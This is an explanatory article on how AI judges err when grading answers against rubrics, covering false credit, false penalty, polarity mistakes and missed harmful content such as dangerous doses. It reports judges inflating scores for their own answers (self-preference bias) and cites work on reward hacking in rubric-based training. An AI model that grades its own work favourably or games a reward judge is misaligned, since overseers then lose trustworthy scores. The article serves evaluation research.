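# False credit and false penalty when AI judges grade answers criterion by criterion

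## What are false credit and false penalty, and what does each do to a score?

When an AI judge grades an answer criterion by criterion, false credit is an error that raises the answer's score, and false penalty is an error that lowers it. This way of grading has spread to questions without a single checkable solution, such as requests for medical, legal or financial advice. Developers write a list of statements about what an answer might contain, a language model decides which of them hold for a given answer, and a formula turns those decisions into a score.

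### Grading against a rubric

Developers call the list a rubric and each statement on it a criterion. Every criterion has a weight in points. A positive criterion describes something good and adds points when the answer meets it, while a negative criterion describes something bad and subtracts them. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of finance and law questions, one negative criterion is that the response discusses Section 355 of the US tax code, which is irrelevant to the question. *PRBench* required each criterion to cover exactly one aspect of the answer, include everything needed to judge whether the answer meets it, and be worded so that most readers would reach the same verdict.

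Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), who present an open-source framework for this kind of grading in *Autorubric*, argue that separate verdicts make a judge's impression of one quality less likely to affect its mark for another than a single overall mark does. They add that separate verdicts let developers find out which criteria the judge handles unreliably.

The judge is the language model that gives the verdicts; some papers call it a grader or a verifier. Its verdict on each criterion is usually binary, met or not met. However, *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets its judge give half credit when a research report partially covers a criterion, so an error there can be half the usual size. Everything below assumes binary verdicts.

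Negative criteria are easy to misread, because "met" means that the answer has the fault described. The grading prompt in *RubricHub* (2026), a dataset of rubrics, includes an example to prevent this mistake. A user asks whether smoking is healthy, and the assistant answers that it is not. The criterion, worth negative points, is that the answer "fails to give the user accurate information". The answer is good, so the right verdict is "not met". A judge that treated "met" as approval would deduct points from good answers and not from bad ones.

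Developers use the resulting total as a benchmark score or a training reward. A benchmark score compares systems or measures one of them against a standard. For example, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) graded the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results in this way and found that they earned 38.2% of the points available for health questions. When the total is a reward, the training algorithm uses it to make the model that wrote the answer, called the policy in the literature, more likely to produce high-scoring kinds of answer. An error in the total misleads readers of a benchmark, and in training it can also change the model, as a later section discusses.

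### HealthBench

Much of the research on judges' errors relies on HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025 and many other groups have reused. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 5,000 multi-turn conversations about health, for which 262 physicians developed 48,562 distinct criteria. Each criterion is worth between -10 and 10 points, but never zero. The model under test replies to a conversation's last message, and the judge then grades the reply against that conversation's criteria one at a time.

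In two examples from Agnoli and colleagues, an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. In the part of the benchmark they used, the median question had 12 criteria, and 12,218 of the 41,180 criteria, about 30%, were negative. That share is high compared with *MOREBENCH* (2025), which grades moral reasoning with weights from -3 to +3 and has fewer than one negative criterion in ten.

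A version of the benchmark for Inspect, the UK government's framework for testing AI models, sorts the criteria by the skill they test. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, 39% of the criteria test completeness and 33% test accuracy, while the rest test context awareness, communication and instruction following. The benchmark also has a harder subset of 1,000 conversations and a "consensus" subset of 3,671 that covers 34 critical behaviors on which physicians agree strongly.

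HealthBench also includes more than 60,000 cases in which physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion, which can be used to check the AI judge. On a random sample of 3,000 of these cases, Agnoli and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians at a macro-F1 of 0.707, where 1 is perfect agreement. The physicians agreed with one another at 0.681. The judge was therefore about as consistent with the physicians as they were among themselves, which is reassuring about the judge, but the physicians' limited agreement casts some doubt on the labels.

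### The four possible errors

Researchers identify a judge's errors by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which stand in for the correct verdicts. These labels usually come from human experts and increasingly from stronger models. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) used three frontier models as references, and all three agreed on 81.5% of 454 HealthBench criteria. On the remaining criteria, whether a judge has erred depends partly on which reference is used. The definitions below treat the reference label as correct.

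A criterion can be positive or negative, and the judge's error can raise the score or lower it. That gives four cases.

| | False credit (score too high) | False penalty (score too low) |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive criterion** | The answer lacks the good thing, and the judge marks the criterion as met | The answer has the good thing, and the judge marks the criterion as unmet |
| **Negative criterion** | Missed violation: the answer contains the bad thing, and the judge marks the criterion as unmet | False alarm: the answer is free of the bad thing, and the judge marks the criterion as met |

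A violation here means that the answer does what a negative criterion describes. A judge that is too ready to mark criteria as met gives false credit on positive criteria and false penalties on negative ones (the table's diagonal), so "lenient" and "strict" do not describe its tendency unless we specify whether the criteria are positive or negative.

A criterion's wording also affects which wrong verdict produces false credit. A rubric writer who wants to discourage dangerous doses can write "recommends a dangerous dose" at -8 points or "does not recommend a dangerous dose" at +8. The positive version is an absence-based criterion, one that requires an error or unwanted content to be absent. If the judge overlooks the dose, the result is false credit under either wording, but the wrong verdict is "unmet" in the negative version and "met" in the positive one. This makes the literature harder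 to interpret. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tracked the errors of training judges on datasets in which every weight was positive. Its rubrics could therefore cover unwanted content only through absence-based criteria, and missed violations and false alarms in the strict sense, which require negative criteria, could not occur.

### Precision, recall and Youden's J

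Studies of judges often use three statistics. Precision is the share of cases marked as met that really are met. Recall is the share of cases that really are met that the judge marks as met. Youden's J, which comes from diagnostic testing, is recall minus the share of unmet cases that the judge marks as met. A perfect judge has a J of 1, a judge whose verdicts carry no information has a J of 0, and a judge that is wrong more often than chance has a negative J.

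*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a judge's recall, precision and J differed. The judge was tested on 1,000 labeled answers, of which 83 contained a safety violation. It caught 63 of the violations and missed 20, and it raised 133 false alarms among the 917 clean answers. Its recall was 63/83, or 0.76, but its precision was 63/196, or 0.32, because two thirds of its alarms were false. J is recall minus the false alarm rate, which was 14.5%, so J was 0.76 - 0.145, or about 0.61.

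Whether false credit and false penalty lower precision or recall depends on the sign of the criterion. On a positive criterion, false credit means marking an unmet case as met, which lowers precision. On a negative criterion, it means missing a violation by marking a met case as unmet, which lowers recall. False penalty does the reverse, lowering recall on positive criteria and precision on negative ones. All four errors lower J. If precision is calculated over a whole rubric that has both positive and negative criteria, it mixes errors that inflate scores with errors that deflate them, so a reader cannot tell from precision alone which way the scores have moved.

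The more familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative" make this worse, because what counts as positive varies between papers. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a false positive is an unsatisfied criterion that the judge marks as satisfied. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), "unmet" is the positive class, so a false positive is a satisfied criterion that the judge rejects. The second paper also offers the clearer terms "over-acceptance" and "over-rejection", but these describe verdicts, not scores. On a negative criterion, over-acceptance is a false alarm and lowers the answer's score.

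The choice of positive class can also make a judge look much better or worse. If clean answers are counted as positive, the judge with 133 false alarms sees its precision rise from 0.32 to 0.98 (784/804) with the same verdicts. Youden's J is 0.61 under either labeling, which is one reason Collot and colleagues prefer it.

### Two formulas for the score

HealthBench divides the points an answer earns by the positive points available. Write *w* for a criterion's weight, with its sign, and *v* for the judge's verdict on it, 1 for met and 0 for unmet. Let *P* be the sum of the positive weights. Then

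score = Σ *wv* / *P*

An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1. The score falls below 0 whenever the penalties exceed the points earned. Plesner and colleagues call this score the signed fraction. Shi and colleagues found that a substantial proportion of the HealthBench responses from their Llama-3.1 models scored zero or less. HealthBench keeps negative scores for single conversations, averages over all conversations with equal weight, and then clips the average to the range from 0 to 1.

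The other common formula keeps every answer between 0 and 1. An answer earns a positive criterion's weight by meeting it, and it earns the absolute weight of a negative criterion when the judge marks that criterion as unmet. The denominator is the sum of all absolute weights. With *N* for the total size of the negative weights, ignoring their sign, this comes to

score = (Σ *wv* + *N*) / (*P* + *N*)

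Mahmoud and colleagues use this 0-to-1 score as their training reward, as do Plesner and colleagues for PRBench. It equals the signed fraction you would get after rewriting every negative criterion as a positive one that is met when the fault is absent. For any fixed rubric, the two formulas rank answers to the same question in the same order, because each is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. They can differ on averages over many questions because the rescaling varies between rubrics.

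MOREBENCH argues in its appendix for counting the negative weights in the denominator. With the signed fraction, clipping can erase the difference between an answer that meets no criteria and one that meets no positive criteria and at least one negative one. This objection applies less to HealthBench, which clips only the average, than to systems that clip each answer's score, such as Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric. In Autorubric, an answer whose true score is already below zero loses nothing more for another violation, so the score doesn't change if the judge misses that violation. For rubrics that contain only penalties, where the signed fraction would divide by zero, Autorubric starts the score at 1 and lowers it in proportion to the penalty weight the answer incurs.

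### One answer, four verdicts

Suppose a user describes symptoms and wants advice, and the rubric for the reply has four criteria:

- names the likely diagnosis (+7)
- advises urgent care (+5)
- uses plain language (+3)
- recommends a dangerous dose (-8)

The reply names the diagnosis, uses plain language and recommends a dangerous dose. It does not advise urgent care. Its correct total is 7 + 3 - 8 = 2 of the 15 available points, a signed fraction of 0.13. Its correct score on the 0-to-1 scale is 10 of 23 points, or 0.43. The table shows the score when the judge gets exactly one of the four verdicts wrong.

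| Judge's error | Signed fraction | 0-to-1 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/15 = 0.13 | 10/23 = 0.43 |
| False credit on "advises urgent care" | 7/15 = 0.47 | 15/23 = 0.65 |
| Missed violation on "recommends a dangerous dose" | 10/15 = 0.67 | 18/23 = 0.78 |
| False penalty on "uses plain language" | -1/15 = -0.07 | 7/23 = 0.30 |

The missed violation distorts the score the most here. The same reply would also earn 0.67 if it did not mention a dangerous dose at all, so the total doesn't distinguish the dangerous reply from the safe one. The error is large because the criterion's weight is 8. A false penalty on a criterion worth +8 would move the score just as far down, so the arithmetic alone doesn't settle whether a missed violation is the worst kind of error, a question discussed in a later section.

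A false alarm cannot happen on this reply, because the dangerous dose is really there, but one could happen in a worked example from Inspect Evals. A woman with type 2 diabetes who is afraid of needles asks about insulin, and the reply meets all four positive criteria, earning 22 out of 22 points. There are also two negative criteria, one of which is worth -8 for fabricated clinical information. If the judge had wrongly detected a fabrication, the score would have dropped from 1.0 to 14/22, or 0.64.

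### How errors add up and cancel

The effect of any set of errors follows from one subtraction. Let *t* be the true verdict on a criterion, again 1 for met and 0 for unmet. The judged score is Σ *wv* / *P*, the true score is Σ *wt* / *P*, and the difference between them is

score error = Σ *w*(*v* - *t*) / *P*

A correct verdict adds nothing to the error, because *v* and *t* are equal. When the judge marks an unmet criterion as met, *v* - *t* is +1 and the criterion contributes its weight, which raises the score if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. When the judge marks a met criterion as unmet, *v* - *t* is -1, so a positive weight lowers the score and a negative weight raises it. These four cases are the cells of the table of errors. On the 0-to-1 score, the constant *N* cancels in the subtraction and the same sum is divided by *P* + *N*, so every error shrinks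 by the same factor, which is 15/23 in the dose example.

An error on a negative criterion can change the signed fraction by more than 1 when a rubric has few positive points, because those points are the denominator. If a rubric has 5 positive points and one criterion worth -10, a missed violation raises the signed fraction by 10/5, or 2. The same error raises the 0-to-1 score by 10/15, or 0.67.

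The error is a sum of positive and negative terms, so errors can offset one another within a single answer. Suppose the judge misses the dangerous dose in the example and also fails to recognize the correct diagnosis. These errors contribute +8 and -7, giving a score of 3/15, or 0.20, when the true score is 0.13. The total is off by only 0.07 even though half of the verdicts are wrong, including the two on the heaviest criteria.

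False credit and false penalties have many more chances to cancel out in an average over many answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies to questions like the one above recommend a dangerous dose. A judge misses 20 of the 50 and wrongly flags 19 of the other 950. The missed violations add 20 × 8 points in total and the false alarms remove 19 × 8, so the average score is almost exactly right. A developer who compared only average scores with those from human graders would not notice that the judge misses 40% of the dangerous recommendations.

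A single error is even harder to see in the average. Plesner and colleagues calculated that reversing one verdict on the hard HealthBench questions moves a model's overall score by 0.00085 on average, and that no single verdict in any of their test sets could move it by more than 0.0125. They add that the calculation leaves out correlated errors, which are the ones that matter here. Random errors in both directions tend to average out as the number of answers grows, but an error repeated on the same kind of criterion does not, unless an opposite error happens to balance it.

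Such a balance also depends on the answers, and it can fail when the judge turns to a different model. Collot and colleagues give the relation for a single behavior. If a share *x* of a model's answers really show it, the judge will report

measured share = recall × *x* + (rate of unmet cases marked as met) × (1 - *x*)

The judge with 20 missed violations and 19 false alarms has a recall of 0.60 and marks 2% of clean answers as violations. For the model with violations in 5% of its answers, it reports a violation rate of 4.9%. If its error rates stayed the same on a safer model with violations in only 1% of answers, it would report about 2.6%, making that model's average score too low. This is because the safer model has fewer violations for the judge to miss and more clean answers for it to flag wrongly.

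The true gap between the two models is 4 percentage points, and the measured gap is about 2.3. The ratio of the measured gap to the true gap is 0.58, which is the judge's Youden's J. When a judge's error rates are steady, the measured difference between models on a criterion is the true difference multiplied by J.

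## Do model judges err toward generosity or toward strictness?

Studies have found both generosity and strictness. Judges that check a weak model's answers against specific criteria mostly err by giving false credit, while most judges that grade essays on a scale score them lower than human raters do. The direction depends on the judge, the task, the reference labels and how many of the criteria the answers actually meet.

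### Seven judges against a panel of frontier models

Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges for their training experiments. Each judge graded answers by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. The reference label for each criterion was the majority vote of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Every criterion in their datasets has a positive weight, so false positives are false credit and false negatives are false penalties. The table gives all figures in percent.

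| Judge | Medical: false credit | False penalty | Agreement | Science: false credit | False penalty | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 92.6 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 93.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 92.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.7 | 1.4 | 91.0 | 8.4 | 1.2 | 90.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 90.4 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 7.7 | 2.9 | 89.4 | 13.0 | 2.2 | 84.8 |
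| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 82.9 | 19.8 | 4.4 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 61.9 | 31.0 | 1.5 | 67.5 |

All seven judges gave more false credit than false penalties in both fields. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most extreme, giving false credit in more than a third of its medical verdicts and false penalties in only 1%.

These percentages are shares of all verdicts, since a judge's agreement, false credit and false penalties add up to 100 in each field, apart from rounding. The paper calls them false-positive and false-negative rates, but those rates are normally calculated by dividing false credit by the number of unmet criteria and false penalties by the number of met ones.

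The difference is large here because the answers were poor. In another part of the study, the same small model earned about 29% of the available points on medical questions before any training. If the answers in the table met about 30% of their criteria, the judges had more than twice as many chances to give false credit as false penalties.

On that assumption, GPT-4o-mini credited about 15% of the unmet medical criteria (10.3/70) and rejected about 23% of the met ones (6.8/30), so it was more likely to misjudge a criterion the answer met than one it didn't. The same was true of GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-5-nano erred at roughly equal rates in both directions, and GPT-5-mini was lenient. Qwen3-30B-A3B was lenient by any measure, crediting about 53% of the unmet criteria and rejecting about 3% of the met ones.

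The 30% is approximate, since it comes from a different sample of questions and counts criteria by their weight, but the conclusion about GPT-4o-mini holds over a fairly wide range. A judge's two error rates are equal when the share of criteria met equals the share of its errors that are false penalties. For GPT-4o-mini in medicine, that share is 6.8/17.1, or 40%, so its false penalty rate was the higher of the two if the answers met fewer than 40% of the criteria. In science the break-even point is 18%. The small model's science answers earned about 30% of the points even when all three panel members had to agree, so GPT-4o-mini was probably lenient there by both measures. The same judge seems to have leaned in different directions in the two fields.

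Some members of the panel also lean toward generosity or strictness. Mahmoud and colleagues scored each member against the other two. On medical criteria, Gemini 3 Pro gave false credit in 3.8% of verdicts and false penalties in 0.9%. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 1.0% and 3.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly balanced. Other judges would therefore probably look more generous if GPT-5.4 alone were the reference than if Gemini 3 Pro were.

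The researchers checked the panel against human experts, using about 3,200 verdicts per field on answers by older GPT-4 models. The panel members reached a macro-F1 between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it is unclear how many of its disagreements with the panel are its own errors. GPT-4o-mini did worse, at 76.3 and 74.5. Macro-F1 averages performance on met and unmet criteria, so these scores do not show whether the panel is stricter or more generous than the experts.

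### How false credit arises

Mahmoud and colleagues also examined why judges give false credit. They collected 53,447 cases in which GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B, used as the judge in a training run, credited a criterion that all three panel members rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and all four judges' explanations, then wrote one sentence on what the lenient judge had failed to enforce. The researchers grouped these sentences into three types of failure, and a smaller model assigned each case to one.

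One criterion in their medical data asks the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. It can illustrate all three types:

- **Accepting part of a compound criterion (36.0%).** The answer compares plasma and red cells but leaves out the dilution, and the judge marks the criterion as met. Nearly all cases of this type involve a missing condition like this one. The others are lists with too few items.
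- **Treating unstated content as stated (34.6%).** The answer mentions that anemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge supplies the mechanism itself. This type also includes answers that make the main claim without a reason or qualification that the criterion requires.
- **Accepting a related topic for the precise claim (29.4%).** The answer discusses changes to the blood in pregnancy in general terms. In most of these cases the judge checked only the broad topic, and in the rest it accepted a similar but different concept.

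The grading prompt told the judge to mark a criterion as met only if every part of it was met, with an exception for lists of examples introduced by phrases such as "for example". A lack of instructions therefore does not explain the missing conditions.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. This suggests that a better judge makes fewer errors of the same kinds. The types can overlap, since an answer that omits a required reason could count as missing a condition or missing support. The sample contains only false credit, so we cannot use it to determine how common false penalties are or what causes them.

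### How false penalties arise

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* presents RuVerBench, a benchmark that provides evidence on both errors. It has 2,458 cases, each consisting of a model's output, one criterion and a human label. In 1,615 cases, the output is a research report, with an average length of about 7,100 tokens (word fragments). In the other 843, it is the full record of an AI agent's work on a coding task, including tool calls and their results, with an average length of about 49,400 tokens. Hired annotators and an internal group labeled every case separately. The two groups agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

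The researchers read the wrong verdicts of frontier models and found two main patterns. Sometimes the models accepted partial evidence as full satisfaction of a criterion, much like the false credit described above. Other times they added requirements that the criterion does not contain, such as a specific wording or line of reasoning, which leads to false penalties.

In one case, a research report described GitHub's filters for code that matches public repositories. The human label was "met", but Claude Opus 4.7 marked the criterion as unmet because the report did not explicitly call the filter a necessary mitigation. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as required, or applied conditions that the situation had not triggered.

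Judges can also give false credit by replacing the criterion with a rule of their own. One criterion required the agent to write to the user in Chinese. The agent wrote in English, but DeepSeek V4 Pro marked the criterion as met on the grounds that English matched the user's prompt.

A judge has to accept paraphrase but still require the details that the criterion names. Misjudging how much an answer must say explicitly can cause both false credit and false penalties. A criterion that doesn't specify this makes both errors more likely, and even a careful human label then reflects one reading of it.

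### Strict on one task, permissive on another

RuVerBench measures judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the met criteria that a judge labels correctly and the unmet criteria that it labels correctly. A judge therefore can't score well simply by favoring the more common label. Youden's J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. The researchers calculated balanced accuracy for each category of criteria and averaged the results.

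| Judge | Research reports | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judges are close to the human annotators. The comparison probably favors the humans slightly, because their verdicts helped determine the final labels. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weakest of the 18 judges, is barely better than chance on research reports.

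These scores may still be higher than the same judges would reach on ordinary rubrics, because the researchers removed criteria that were ambiguous or that combined several independent conditions. In the data of Mahmoud and colleagues, false credit most often came from judges accepting an answer that met only part of a compound criterion, so the benchmark leaves out many of the criteria on which judges are too generous.

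Whether the judges were generous or strict depended on the model and the task. On coding, GPT-5.4 was strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 were more permissive and sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, Gemini was still permissive, but Claude was strict about factual and formatting details. GPT-5.4 became permissive and often accepted partial reasoning or near matches.

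The mix of met and unmet criteria could explain part of this. The research cases contain 631 met and 984 unmet criteria, while the coding cases contain 698 met and 145 unmet. A judge that got 10% of each kind wrong would give about 98 false credits and 63 false penalties on the research reports, and about 15 and 70 on the coding tasks. It would look generous on research and strict on coding, even though it judged both the same way. This fits the shift in GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.7 moved in the opposite direction, so at least some of the difference must come from the judges.

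The three top judges also tended to make different mistakes. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding tasks. The researchers conclude that a judge's own tendencies explain its errors better than the difficulty of the criteria does.

That conclusion seems a little too strong. Judges this accurate would share few errors even if they erred independently. If the overlap is the number of cases both judges missed divided by the number at least one missed, independent errors at these rates would give an overlap of roughly 4% on research reports and 7% on coding. The observed overlap is about three or four times as high, so some cases seem to be hard for all the judges. But most errors are specific to one judge, so it is difficult to say that model judges share a tendency toward generosity or strictness.

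### Harder cases in instruction following

Judges do much worse on cases chosen because judges disagree about them. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,486 such cases, drawn from tests of how well models follow instructions. Four models first graded complete rubrics, and the researchers kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed. The same four models then graded each of these criteria separately. The cases on which they now agreed became the easy set of 2,034. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the arguments about the remaining cases, and those on which the two agreed became the hard set of 1,452.

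GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as a judge, had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard one, where its J was only 0.12. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better on the hard set, at 55.7%. The best score there was 84.8%, by o3, but o3 had helped decide the labels. Gemini 3 Pro was second, at 83.0%.

The reference labels are also less certain than those in RuVerBench. In a check of 160 cases, they matched human annotators' labels 85.0% of the time. The benchmark measures how judges perform on contested criteria, so its scores are not error rates for a typical rubric.

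In a separate experiment by Pan and colleagues, three judges graded the same answers by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they graded each rubric in one pass without giving reasons, GPT-5.1 marked 55% of the criteria as met and GPT-4o marked 80%. At least one of these scores must be wrong by 12.5 points or more, but without reference labels for these answers we can't tell whether GPT-4o was too generous, GPT-5.1 was too strict, or both.

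The gap narrowed when the judges graded one criterion at a time and explained each verdict before giving it, with the three scores ranging from 62% to 74%. So a judge's apparent generosity or strictness depends partly on the grading procedure. This is relevant to the table from Mahmoud and colleagues, whose judges explained each verdict but graded all of an answer's criteria in a single call.

### When a judge grades its own answers

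The direction of a judge's errors can also depend on which model wrote the answer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured how often a judge marked criteria as met when the answer had failed them. They divided the judge's rate on its own answers by its average rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means the judge shows no self-preference, though it may be equally lenient toward all models.

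Two of their benchmarks have objective labels. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and the researchers turned each hidden test of the code into a criterion. On IFEval, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On LiveCodeBench, most judges significantly favored their own code. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5.

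GPT-5's ratio is less serious than it sounds, because 97% of its verdicts on LiveCodeBench were correct. Its false credit was still heavily concentrated on its own code. This may be because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the cases by how often all 12 judges had been right about them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, so difficulty cannot explain all of the concentration. For GPT-OSS-120B the ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, which suggests that difficulty explains more of its apparent self-preference.

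HealthBench, the medical benchmark, has no indisputable labels, so the researchers used the majority vote of five models as the reference. After subtracting each judge's average leniency, they found that GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points too high. Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 27B did not favor their own answers. An extra 4.6 points could change the ranking of leading models.

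Judges can also favor other models from their own family. The most lenient judge in the first table, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was grading answers by another Qwen model, so family preference may have contributed to its false credit. The contribution was probably small, because when Pombal and colleagues tested a Qwen 3 model of the same size on its own answers, its ratio never exceeded 1.08.

### Essays and other graded scales

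The clearest evidence of strict judging comes from criteria with several ordered levels, unlike the met-or-unmet verdicts considered so far. When a judge places an answer at a lower level than the human label, the answer's score drops, just as it does with a false penalty.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested judges on seven human-rated datasets of this kind. Three of the judges were language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Two others, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and no explanation. Jev and all three language models gave lower average ratings than the human raters on six of the seven datasets, which include dialogues and assistant replies as well as essays. Increasing the language models' reasoning effort or using more expensive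 models from the same companies did not change this.

The gap was largest on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners. Human raters gave levels 4 and 5, the top of the scale, in 36.3% of their ratings, while Jev and the three language models each did so in at most 4.2%. Gemini matched the human label 29.8% of the time, and the other two language models did so about 15% of the time. A human rater matched the average of the other raters 51.4% of the time.

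Some of this gap comes from how the researchers computed the labels. They averaged the raters' levels and rounded up when the average fell exactly halfway between two levels, as 46.8% of the ELLIPSE averages did. Rounding these down instead would lower the labels by almost half a level on average, enough to remove the Decider's apparent strictness. Its grades averaged 0.46 levels below the published labels, but were almost the same on average as the labels rounded down. One version of the Decider matched the published labels 51.0% of the time, about as often as a human rater, so not all AI judges are strict on essays.

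Rao and Callison-Burch suggest several causes for the low ratings, but their data cannot separate these causes. The human raters had each dataset's instructions, while the judges had criteria written by the researchers. Raters may have followed conventions that the judges never saw, such as how many small mistakes a top-level essay can contain. The judges may also read criteria too literally, tend to avoid the highest level, or share tendencies from similar training data. Earlier studies they cite found that language models penalize minor errors that human essay raters discount. This pattern resembles the added requirements in RuVerBench.

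The judges in this study also made many of the same errors. The researchers took the 84 wrong verdicts in which Jev had been most confident across the seven datasets, and found that the language models repeated Jev's answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. The top judges on RuVerBench had much less overlap, although the studies are not directly comparable. The 84 cases come from one judge's most confident errors, and human raters disagreed with one another on many of them. If judges share a misunderstanding of the scale, adding more judges will not cancel it out.

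### What a claim of leniency can rest on

The evidence supports claims about particular judges better than claims about model judges in general. Qwen3-30B-A3B gave far too much credit to the answers it graded, and a different reference panel or share of met criteria would be unlikely to reverse that finding. For stronger judges, the imbalance between false credit and false penalty depends on the task and is smaller than the differences between reasonable reference labels.

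A judge that is generous on one set of answers can be strict on another, because the balance of its errors depends on how many criteria the answers meet. GPT-4o-mini's estimated error rates in the medical domain are 15% on unmet criteria and 23% on met ones. On the weak answers in the original test, 10.3% of verdicts were false credit and 6.8% were false penalties, so the errors would raise the model's score overall. If the rates stayed the same for a better model whose answers met 80% of the criteria, about 3% of verdicts would be false credit and 18% would be false penalties, which would lower that model's score.

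Nearly all the evidence above also concerns positive criteria or quality scales, so it does not establish how judges err on negative criteria. A judge could be too quick to find both good and bad content, or it could overlook both. Overall agreement with human graders would not distinguish these cases.

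## How well do judges detect harmful content that should cost points?

The share of violations that judges catch ranges from almost none to nine in ten. It depends heavily on what the judge can see, whether its instructions mention the fault, and how many false alarms it raises. Most available figures come from tasks that resemble grading a negative criterion, such as deciding whether a whole answer is unsafe, and very few concern negative criteria themselves.

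### Polarity mistakes

A judge that only considers whether the answer is good on a given point will usually reach the right verdict on a positive criterion, but always the wrong one on a negative criterion, because there a good answer should get "not met". Criteria that begin with "fails to" add a second negation. The judge has to work out that a good answer does not fail, that the description is therefore false, and that the verdict is "not met".

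Suppose a user has missed a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks what to do. Two answers each earn all 10 available positive points, but only one warns against doubling the next dose. The rubric has one negative criterion, "fails to warn against taking a double dose", worth -8. The table shows what happens when the judge confuses "met" with "good".

| | Correct verdict | Correct score | Mistaken verdict | Resulting score |
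|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the warning | Not met | 10/10 = 1.0 | Met | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| Answer without the warning | Met | 2/10 = 0.2 | Not met | 10/10 = 1.0 |

The judge interprets both answers correctly but still ranks them the wrong way round. It deducts the 8 points from the answer that includes the warning instead of the one that omits it. A judge that always made this mistake would have a Youden's J of -1 on the criterion.

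Developers try to prevent the mistake through the grading prompt. The HealthBench-style prompt in *RubricHub* has the judge write an explanation and then a true-or-false value, "criteria_met". The judge is instructed to report whether the criterion is met, not whether the response is good. The smoking example described earlier covers the double negation. In another example, the criterion contains no negation ("Is overly verbose") and the response is concise, so the value is false. Plesner and colleagues also warned their reference judge not to confuse meeting a criterion with being a good response.

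*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal questions with 12,337 criteria, uses a longer version. Its prompt adds that a negative criterion may mention things a good answer would do, and that the judge should ignore these and look only for the fault. This is necessary for criteria such as one that deducts 8 points if the answer accepts that money sent between friends was a loan, without questioning this or offering counterarguments. An answer that offers counterarguments matches some of the criterion's words, so a careless judge could mark the criterion as met. The prompt also tells the judge whether the criterion is negative.

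*RubricHub* also has a prompt for writing penalty-only rubrics, in which every criterion must use wording such as "Penalize if ...". This wording makes it obvious that a criterion subtracts points, but many of the penalties still contain a second negation because they are for things the answer leaves out, such as cautions about risk.

Both grading prompts have features that could make judges miss violations. Each requires the judge to mark a criterion as met only if every part of it holds, and LexRubric's prompt also requires "not met" when a match would take several steps of inference. These rules guard against false credit on positive criteria, but on negative criteria they give the judge a reason to excuse harmful advice that is implied or that fits only part of the description. All the examples of negative criteria in the two prompts also show answers without the fault, so the judge never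 sees an example of a violation that should be marked as met.

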